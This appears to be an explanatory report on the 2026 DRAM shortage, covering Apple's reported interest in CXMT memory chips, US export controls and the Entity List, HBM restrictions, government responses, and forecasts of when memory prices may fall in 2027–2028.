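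If Apple did get some of these chips, a Chinese phone maker would have to look for replacements from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron, and the world's total memory supply would stay the same. The volume would also be small. TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) puts CXMT's expected capacity at about 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. World output is about 2.25 million a month, judging by CSIS's figures for OpenAI's wafer agreements. CXMT would therefore have 13 percent of the world's wafers, but only about 10 percent of its DRAM output after allowing for CXMT's 30 percent handicap in output per wafer. If Apple bought a tenth of CXMT's production, it would get about 1 percent of the world's DRAM.

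The same facts weaken the case that buying from CXMT would do much harm now. A company that can sell every chip at a high price gains little revenue from one more customer. CXMT refused Apple a lower price for LPDDR5X mobile memory and kept its price at or above the Korean suppliers' level, so these chips were not cheap, although Akhter's title calls them that. Micron could also replace any sales it lost to CXMT during the shortage, because other customers would buy its chips.

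The main risk comes from what Apple buys after the shortage. A CXMT chip that passes Apple's tests in 2026 could go into iPhones in 2028, when CXMT may have spare capacity and need customers. Akhter can therefore be right both that the plan would not relieve the shortage and that it is dangerous in the long term. His critics could answer that the government has time to limit those later purchases. Opponents of the plan reply that once Apple has approved a chip for phones sold in China, it could easily use it in phones sold elsewhere.

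### The case for more suppliers

Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said the scale of the shortage meant that "we have to look at all options", including more American production by existing suppliers, according to *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apple argues that Chinese chips could give makers of nonsensitive consumer electronics short-term relief, CSIS reports. Some analysts have urged the United States to consider the idea seriously, although CSIS thinks its costs and benefits need much fuller study.

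A credible fourth supplier could also give buyers more bargaining power by making it harder for the three largest DRAM makers, which have fixed prices before, to keep prices high. Apple reportedly hoped to use CXMT this way, but MacRumors reports that CXMT refused to undercut Samsung and SK hynix, which left them with more pricing power. The tactic would work better if supply and demand were balanced.

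The three large makers oppose letting Chinese competitors into the market and say government intervention could distort it. Micron urged the Trump administration to reject Apple's plan, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Micron's warning about subsidized competition may be correct, but the company would have a commercial reason to give it even if it were wrong.

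### What would the Entity List change?

Several American rules already apply to Chinese memory makers, and they restrict different things:

| Rule | Company | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Section 1260H list | CXMT and YMTC | Labels them Chinese military companies, without banning private purchases |
| Export rule for advanced chip factories (EAR 744.23) | CXMT | Exporters need a license to supply factories that make advanced DRAM |
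| Commerce Department's Entity List | YMTC, but not CXMT as of August 2026 | Exporters need a license to supply the company |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | CXMT and YMTC | Federal agencies may not buy products that use their chips from December 23, 2027 |

None of these rules stops Apple from buying standard chips for phones. Stanciuc explains that an American company needs a license to share product information with CXMT or YMTC, which it would have to do for a customized chip. Khan said Apple does not customize its memory much, so it could avoid that requirement by buying standard chips.

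The Entity List would not change this, because it controls what a company can buy from the United States, not what it can sell. Akhter acknowledges this, but expects a listing to discourage Western buyers as well as restrict access to tools. He cites Apple's 2022 decision to drop a plan to buy flash memory from YMTC, which he says came after YMTC was listed. But Apple had shelved the plan by October, two months before Commerce put YMTC on the Entity List, because of political pressure and YMTC's place on a lesser watch list.

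Earlier listings had very different results:

| Company | Product | Listed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | DRAM | October 2018 | Stopped production within five months |
| SMIC | Processors and other chips | December 2020 | Continued to operate |
| YMTC | Flash | December 2022 | Grew to about 14 percent of world flash shipments by mid-2026 |

Fujian Jinhua was still setting up its first production line when it lost its American equipment suppliers. CXMT is more like YMTC. It has three working factories, and in September 2026 it began mass production with its fifth-generation process, according to *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (Zhang and Tao, 2026). The company says the process has a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated lines) of 11.95 nanometers. The US export rule for advanced factories, introduced in 2022, set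 the limit for DRAM at 18 nanometers. CXMT's progress shows that the existing controls have slowed it less than the officials who wrote them hoped.

A listing would cover more than the factory rule, including equipment and parts for CXMT's older production lines. It could still slow the company's expansion, especially if Japan and the Netherlands restricted their tools too, but slower expansion would also worsen the shortage. If a listing prevented CXMT from growing by 20 percent, the world would have about 2 percent less DRAM. Prices would be 11 percent higher than without the listing if the price elasticity of demand were −0.2, and 4 percent higher if it were −0.5. American buyers would pay part of that increase even if they bought no Chinese chips.

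### What Washington, CXMT and Apple did next

On July 14, a month before Akhter's article, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to speed up a formal review of CXMT for the Entity List. They also wanted the government to bar American companies from using CXMT or YMTC memory in AI systems, data centers, federal computers and critical infrastructure. That ban might still have allowed Apple to buy the two companies' memory for iPhones sold in China, which fall outside those categories.

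On July 29, seven senators from both parties asked Apple to promise not to use Chinese memory in any product, and to reply by August 21. Lutnick told the *Wall Street Journal* on August 14 that the administration was "not in favor" of the purchases and that he had told Apple so. Stanciuc points out that Lutnick had no rule he could use to enforce that view.

CXMT challenged its Pentagon designation as a Chinese military company in a Washington federal court on August 28. The Pentagon first listed the company in January 2025 and kept it on the list after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). It had briefly removed both CXMT and YMTC in February without explanation, CSIS reports. Mark Shi, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), said the case would test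 whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough for a military label. A victory for CXMT would remove the label but not affect the export rules.

Commerce has been cautious about listing CXMT. Akhter writes that officials removed the company from a draft list in 2024, and that it later passed the review required for listing but did not appear on the published list. On November 12, 2026, Senate Intelligence Committee chair Tom Cotton urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the American market and deny it American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). His letter suggests that Commerce had done neither by then.

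Apple had tested CXMT's chips by the summer and was reportedly still considering the company as a supplier in September. *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* (Yang, 2026) noted that CXMT's lack of capacity could leave Apple without chips even if the government approved the deal. Dell and HP have another reason for caution, because they sell computers to federal agencies and would have to keep Chinese memory out of those products once the purchasing ban takes effect.

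### How China might respond

China has several ways to retaliate if the United States lists CXMT. In 2023 it banned operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, a move widely seen as a response to US export controls. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after Washington announced new chip restrictions. On June 22, 2026, it announced a ban on selling 10 US organizations goods with both civilian and military uses (Hsiao, 2026, *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*).

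Akhter argues that restraint would not protect the United States because Beijing acts in its own interests, but the timing of the 2024 minerals ban suggests that American decisions affect when it acts. The two governments have also agreed to hold back some measures against each other. Under a trade truce, Washington in November 2025 suspended for a year its "affiliates rule", which would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms, according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. Concern for that truce may help explain why CXMT stayed off the list. An August rumor that President Trump would use Apple's request as a bargaining chip with President Xi had weaker support, and AppleInsider's *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool* (2026) doubted it.

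Chinese state media present the dispute as proof that American restrictions backfire. *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who call the blacklists "self-imposed shackles". That is a fair description of Apple's higher costs, but China's own phone makers are just as short of memory and have first claim on CXMT's output.

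### Export controls on HBM

HBM matters more to national security than phone memory does, because the most powerful AI chips depend on it. In December 2024 the United States began requiring licenses for exports of HBM to China. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB per second per square millimeter, which included every type in production at the time. It also applies to Samsung and SK hynix, because their factories use American technology.

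During the shortage, manufacturers lose few sales by following this policy and staying out of China, because they can sell all the HBM they make to Nvidia, Google and other permitted customers. In a glut, they would have more reason to lobby against the rule.

The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own HBM, and CXMT is the obvious company to make it. Even a small part of CXMT's capacity could supply memory for many AI chips. At the density of SK hynix's HBM3, a 300-millimeter wafer holds about 1,400 GB. If CXMT used a tenth of its 300,000 monthly wafers for HBM and half the chips worked, it would make about 21 million GB a month, enough for some 74,000 AI chips with 288 GB each. This estimate is optimistic because CXMT has yet to match the Korean companies' density or experience in stacking.

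For this reason, limits on the tools for making HBM probably affect China's AI capacity more than Apple's choice of phone memory would. Phone memory even competes with HBM for CXMT's wafers. Counterpoint expects the larger companies to stay ahead. Its analysts told 박 that CXMT's market share, which fell from 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 9 percent in the third, could fall further as rivals ship more HBM4.

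### Production in East Asia

Samsung and SK hynix earned two thirds of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung makes its DRAM in South Korea, SK hynix in South Korea and China, and Micron mostly in Taiwan and Japan. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake in East Asia could therefore cause a much worse shortage than the present one. Buying from the Chinese company CXMT would add another supplier in the same region.

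SK hynix's factory in Wuxi, near Shanghai, shows how closely the two sides depend on each other. By common estimates, it makes a third or more of the company's DRAM, or roughly a tenth of the world's supply, about as much as CXMT makes. SK hynix needs American permission to bring in equipment and Chinese permission to operate the factory, so either government could disrupt it. By the earlier calculation, losing a tenth of supply could raise prices by as much as 69 percent.

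The United States makes less than 2 percent of the world's advanced memory, a share expected to rise to 10 percent, according to the Commerce Department's 2024 announcement of Micron's main award. CSIS gives the same percentages for the share of Micron's own memory made in the United States, and writes that federal support should help raise that share in the next decade. The Commerce Department's version is more plausible, because Micron plans to make 40 percent of its own DRAM in the United States. Even a tenth of world output would not meet American demand in a crisis, but it could supply the most important users.

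### Memory for defense equipment

By common estimates, the US military buys only about 1 percent of the chips sold in the country, so it should get enough memory even in a severe shortage. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require American companies to fill military orders before civilian ones. This power covers Micron but not factories in South Korea, where the government would depend on cooperation.

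Defense contractors have more trouble finding the right memory chips than finding enough of them. Aircraft, radars and missiles stay in service for decades and often use old types of memory, and engineers must test a replacement before installing it. The phase-out of DDR4 is therefore a bigger problem for contractors than the price of DDR5. Micron plans to keep making DDR4 at its factory in Manassas, Virginia, one of the few domestic sources.

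The military also competes for the newest chips. Armed forces that run AI models in their own data centers need HBM and server memory, as cloud providers do, and priority orders for this memory would leave less for the companies that develop the models.

### What governments have done

The US government has mostly paid for factories that will open years from now. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip production. Of that, the Commerce Department has awarded Micron more than $6 billion for factories in Idaho and New York, and SK hynix stands to receive more than $450 million for its American plans, according to CSIS. In January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened memory makers with 100 percent tariffs if they did not build in the United States. Such tariffs could attract factories over time, but they would raise American prices as soon as they took effect.

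South Korea raised its tax credit for large companies' investments in chip factories from 15 to 20 percent in 2025, and its president joined Samsung and SK hynix in announcing the 800 trillion won expansion in 2026. More Korean production would give the United States more supply from a trusted ally, but memory production would remain just as concentrated in East Asia.

Nine American industry associations have asked the US government for faster help. CSIS reports that they want it to support more production in allied countries, negotiate trade deals, review CHIPS Act funding, remove regulatory barriers and ensure that consumer-facing companies get a share of existing supply. Only the last request could make much difference within a year, and it would take memory away from AI data centers, which the government also considers a strategic priority.

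Giving a few essential users priority would cost much less than trying to protect consumer electronics in general. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has asked Lutnick to press the three manufacturers to meet domestic needs, especially those of carmakers. If each new car needs $450 of memory at 2026 prices, the roughly 16 million cars sold in the United States each year need about $7 billion worth, or 0.7 percent of the world's memory sales in 2026.

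## When will it end?

DRAM prices will probably keep rising until about the middle of 2027 and start to fall in early 2028, judging by forecasts from November 2026. Returning to 2025 prices would take a much deeper slump than either of the last two.

### Slower increases, falling prices and 2025 prices

A headline about the end of the shortage can mean that prices are rising more slowly, falling, or back at their 2025 level. These events could be years apart.

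Price growth has slowed sharply since early 2026, but GeekRadar points out that computer makers still pay more each time they renew a contract.

Prices can also stay high after they start to fall. Goldman Sachs expects the average price of conventional DRAM to rise 32 percent in 2027 and fall 19 percent in 2028, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). The 2028 average would still be 7 percent higher than in 2026 (1.32 × 0.81 = 1.07).

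A return to 2025 prices is much further away. If TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast is right, conventional DRAM will end 2026 at 5.5 to 6.6 times its price in the third quarter of 2025, and would have to fall by 82 to 85 percent to return to that level. Production costs do not rule out such a fall, since Micron's phone and PC unit had an operating margin of 29 percent in the summer of 2025.

Even if prices stop rising, memory may still be hard to get. Goldman thinks 2027 could bring the tightest DRAM supply in 15 years, while TrendForce thinks prices may level off in the second half of that year. Both could be right, because a shortage that stays the same size keeps prices high without pushing them higher. Prices are also limited by what buyers can afford, and TrendForce wrote in July 2026 that PC and phone makers were reaching that limit.

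### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

On November 18, 2026, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter. It forecast further increases of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. Compounded, the 2027 increases would leave prices 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026 (1.05 × 1.03 to 1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05).

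TrendForce became more cautious the following week. On November 25 it lowered its forecast of DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.15 trillion, and on November 27 it published two price scenarios, which すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) describes. In the main scenario, manufacturers keep increasing output while growth in server shipments slows, and contract prices for all types of DRAM start falling in the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic scenario, server makers cut their orders, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. On July 30, TrendForce had still expected prices to keep rising in 2027.

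TrendForce said buyers had become less certain about demand. The results of the US midterm elections could affect how fast companies build data centers. Nvidia might change how it helps finance neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. New US export rules also limit the supply of advanced chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies.

The lower revenue forecast is still 69 percent above TrendForce's figure for 2026, but much of that growth comes from price increases that have already happened. The forecast implies DRAM revenue of about $682 billion in 2026, including $238 billion in the fourth quarter. If revenue stayed at the fourth-quarter level throughout 2027, the annual total would rise by 40 percent without further increases in prices or shipments.

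Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities in Hong Kong, cut his forecast for DRAM contract prices in response to TrendForce's weaker outlook. He now expects quarterly increases of 6, 3, 0 and 0 percent in 2027, or 9 percent in total, down from 10, 7, 5 and 3 percent, or 27 percent in total, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期* (2026). He projects that conventional DRAM will be $16 per gigabyte in 2027. For 2028, his main scenario is $8, with $12 if demand is strong and $4 if it is weak.

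TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* raises the possibility of a return to "pre-AI pricing", but only the scenario of $4 per gigabyte comes close. Counterpoint's figures imply an average of about $3.40 for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2025. The main scenario of $8 is about what server memory cost at the peak of the 2018 boom.

Counterpoint expects smaller price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from around the middle of that year. Memory companies expect the shortage to last longer. Samsung said in the summer of 2026 that the shortage could continue until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*). The chairman of the module maker ADATA thinks it could last another decade (Udinmwen, 2026, *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*).

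| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | November 27, 2026 | Prices flat in late 2027, falling from early 2028 | Sells market reports and trades chips on the spot market |
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | Prices stable from around mid-2027 | Sells research to technology companies |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | Average price up 32% in 2027, down 19% in 2028 | Recommends Samsung and SK hynix shares |
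| GF Securities | November 2026 | Price down by half in 2028 | Favors Micron, SK hynix and Samsung shares |
| Samsung | Summer 2026 | Shortage possibly lasting until 2028 | Sells memory and long-term contracts |
| Micron | November 2026 | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026 | Sells memory and long-term contracts |
| ADATA | July 2026 | Shortage possibly lasting another decade | Sells memory modules |

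The two financial firms' forecasts of falling prices are more convincing because lower prices would be bad for shares that the firms recommend. EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026) notes that GF still prefers the three largest DRAM makers.

The head of Apacer, a Taiwanese module maker, predicted that the supply of DRAM chips to companies like his could fall by more than 70 percent in 2027. Apacer had stockpiled $383 million of memory and raised another $124 million to secure supplies, according to Uko (2026), in *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*. His forecast could make that stock more valuable by leading customers to expect shortages, but spending so much on memory also suggests that he believes it.

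Team Group's general manager, Gerry Chen, also expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). Module makers could be right about their own supply even if the overall shortage eases, because chip manufacturers serve customers with long-term agreements first.

### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Forecasters in late 2025 were right that DRAM prices would rise, but badly underestimated how much. That October, TrendForce (2025) correctly predicted that DDR5 contract prices would rise throughout 2026, mostly in the first half. It also expected HBM prices to fall below year-earlier levels, which they had done by the second quarter of 2026, but its forecast for server shipments was much too low.

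| Measure | Forecast | Result or later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM price, first quarter of 2026 | +55–60% (January 2026) | +93–98% |
| Server shipments, 2026 | About +4% (October 2025) | More than +19% (DIGITIMES Research, July 2026) |
| Smartphones, 2026 | −2% (late 2025) | −14.0% (IDC, December 2026) |
| Laptops, 2026 | −2.4% (late 2025) | −13.9% for all PCs (IDC, December 2026) |
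| Memory revenue, 2026 | $551.6 billion (before May 2026) | $1.02 trillion (WSTS, December 2026) |
| Conventional DRAM price, third quarter of 2026 | +13–18% (July 2026) | +13–18% (estimate) |
| Flash price, fourth quarter of 2026 | +15–20% (October 2026) | +8–13% (November 2026) |

All the forecasts in the table are TrendForce's. Its phone and laptop forecasts are for production, whereas IDC counts shipments, but that cannot explain such large differences. TrendForce had warned that it might lower both forecasts again if memory became scarcer.

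The bank UBS doubled its DRAM price forecast in July and put 2026 memory revenue at $992 billion, according to *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* (Zafar, 2026). The revenue figure is within 3 percent of the December estimate from WSTS.

Since October, several forecasters have lowered their estimates. TrendForce cut its fourth-quarter forecast for flash, and Goldman now expects conventional DRAM prices to fall 19 percent in 2028 instead of 5 percent. Forecasters were slow to recognize how fast prices were rising, so they may also underestimate how fast prices will fall, though one boom is not enough evidence to be sure.

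### The last two slumps

In each of the last two slumps, the contract price of the benchmark 8Gb DDR4 chip fell by about two thirds.

| Period | Price change | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 to September 2018 | Nearly tripled (PC modules) | About 27 months |
| September 2018 to December 2019 | −66% ($8.19 to $2.81) | 15 months |
| September 2021 to September 2023 | −68% ($4.10 to $1.30) | 24 months |
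| January 2025 to October 2026 | About 20-fold rise ($1.35 to $27.50) | 21 months |

The boom that began in 2016 had some of the same causes as the present one. Cloud providers were building data centers, phones needed more memory, and manufacturers had invested cautiously after an earlier fall in prices. In late 2018 the cloud providers found they had bought more memory than they needed and cut their orders, just as new production became available. Prices fell for more than a year, even though the use of cloud services kept growing.

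The slump of 2022 and 2023 followed the pandemic. People had bought new computers and phones to work and study at home, and did not need to replace them soon. Device makers had also built up large stocks of chips, so they bought less memory than they used.

A similar slump starting in 2028 would not bring back 2025 prices. If TrendForce's forecast of November 18 is right, conventional DRAM will end 2027 at 5.9 to 8.6 times its price in the third quarter of 2025. A fall of two thirds would leave it at two to three times that 2025 price. If the slump began in January 2028 and lasted as long as the previous two, it would end between the spring of 2029 and early 2030.

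### Is the cycle of shortage and glut over?

Those who think the market has changed permanently point to long-term contracts, demand from AI and the small number of manufacturers. TechInsights argues that long-term agreements could make prices less volatile, and says forecasters increasingly expect profit margins to settle above the average of past cycles. It also thinks demand could exceed current forecasts later in the decade, because those forecasts mostly leave out humanoid robots and other machines that run AI models on their own hardware.

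The small number of manufacturers is weak evidence for a lasting change. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron already made more than 90% of the world's DRAM in 2018, and they still went through two severe slumps.

Strong AI demand makes a long shortage more likely, but it also makes manufacturers more dependent on a few customers. If data centers buy half of all DRAM, a 10 percent cut in their purchases reduces total demand by 5 percent. That is about as large as the 5.1 percent shortage Goldman expects in 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*.

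Goldman expects the shortage to shrink to 1.2 percent in 2028 as CXMT increases production and demand from phone and PC makers weakens. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.2, the earlier formula for shortages gives a price fall of 18 percent, close to Goldman's forecast of 19 percent. If demand in 2028 is only 5 percent lower than Goldman expects, the formula gives a fall of 37 percent.

The most important change is the spread of long-term take-or-pay contracts. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in November 2026 that customers would not easily break contracts their managers had negotiated so thoroughly, and that they wanted more memory over the next five years than Micron could promise.

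A large enough fall in prices would still give customers a reason to break their contracts. Goldman estimates that, over the next two years, conventional DRAM prices would have to be at least 32 to 54 percent below its main forecast to create that incentive. The forecast already includes a 19 percent fall in 2028, so the threshold for that year is 45 to 63 percent below the 2027 average. GF's main scenario, a 50 percent fall, is within this range, and a repeat of the last two slumps would exceed it. Goldman thinks the damage to manufacturers would be limited even if customers did default.

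Contracts could also make prices rise and fall more sharply for buyers without them, such as small businesses and some phone makers. Suppose contracts cover 60 of every 100 chips, and demand falls by 10. Contract customers still have to take their 60, so the entire surplus ends up in the remaining market of 40 chips, where it equals a quarter of normal sales.

### How a glut could develop

Manufacturers are expanding at once, as they did in earlier booms. SK hynix now plans to finish its four factories at Yongin in 2033 instead of 2045. It is investing about 54 trillion won in the second of them and another factory at Cheongju. Samsung has started building an HBM plant about a year earlier than planned, and Micron plans to spend over $10 billion more on factory buildings in its 2027 financial year than in 2026.

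Goldman assumes that CXMT's output, measured in bits, will grow by 48 percent in 2026, 36 percent in 2027 and 32 percent in 2028. CXMT makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM, so its growth in 2027 would add about 3.6 percent to world supply. Morgan Stanley warned in November that new factories opening from late 2027 could reduce manufacturers' profits from 2028.

Stockpiles could turn a modest surplus into a slump. If buyers hold four extra weeks of memory and use it up over half a year, they buy 15 percent less than they use during that time. By the same formula, prices would fall by 57 percent at an elasticity of −0.2, or 28 percent at −0.5. Falling prices also give buyers a reason to wait, which reduces demand further.

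Worries about oversupply had stalled the rise in memory companies' shares by July 2026, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). On November 23 Samsung's shares closed at their lowest price since March and SK hynix's at their lowest since April, even though DRAM prices were still rising. Goldman calculates that these share prices imply no growth in cloud providers' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices 40 percent below its earlier main forecast.

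The cycle of shortage and glut is probably not over, but the next slump may be much easier on the manufacturers. Goldman estimated that if memory prices fell as much as in recent severe downturns, Samsung's operating profit in 2028 would be 54 percent lower than in the main forecast, but its operating margin would still be 35 percent. In 2023, Samsung's chip division made a record loss.

### Signs to watch

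Several figures should show a change before contract prices do.

| Sign | Recent reading | What would suggest falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' stocks | About three weeks of DRAM supply in December 2025 | Several months of rising stocks |
| Spot prices | DDR4 spot price in early September 2026 was 78% above the August contract price | Spot prices below contract prices |
| Canceled server orders | North American cloud providers took up much of the DRAM that Chinese companies gave up | Canceled orders with no new buyer |
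| Cloud providers' spending plans | Rapid growth in 2026, with another rise forecast for 2027 | Flat or lower plans for 2028 |
| Long-term agreements | Customers want more than Micron can promise | Requests for smaller volumes or lower price floors |
| New factories | Several companies have brought projects forward | Early production while server sales slow |

Inventories and canceled orders are probably the most useful signs of when the shortage will end. In November 2025 TrendForce found that manufacturers' inventories were at a recent low and that those of PC makers, module makers and cloud providers were shrinking. A sustained rise in inventories at both manufacturers and customers would show that supply was growing faster than use. A fall in customers' inventories alone is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that memory is scarce or that buyers expect it to get cheaper.

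In November 2026, some buyers of consumer DRAM were already using up their stocks instead of buying more, and TrendForce thought demand for these chips might be weaker than expected in 2027. The Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond were also supplying more of them as the largest manufacturers concentrated on servers. Prices for the memory used in televisions and network equipment could therefore weaken before server memory prices do.

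Shoppers will wait longer than large buyers for lower prices. If contract prices start falling in January 2028 and take about 18 weeks to affect finished products, as in the earlier phone example, the first cheaper devices would reach shops around May.
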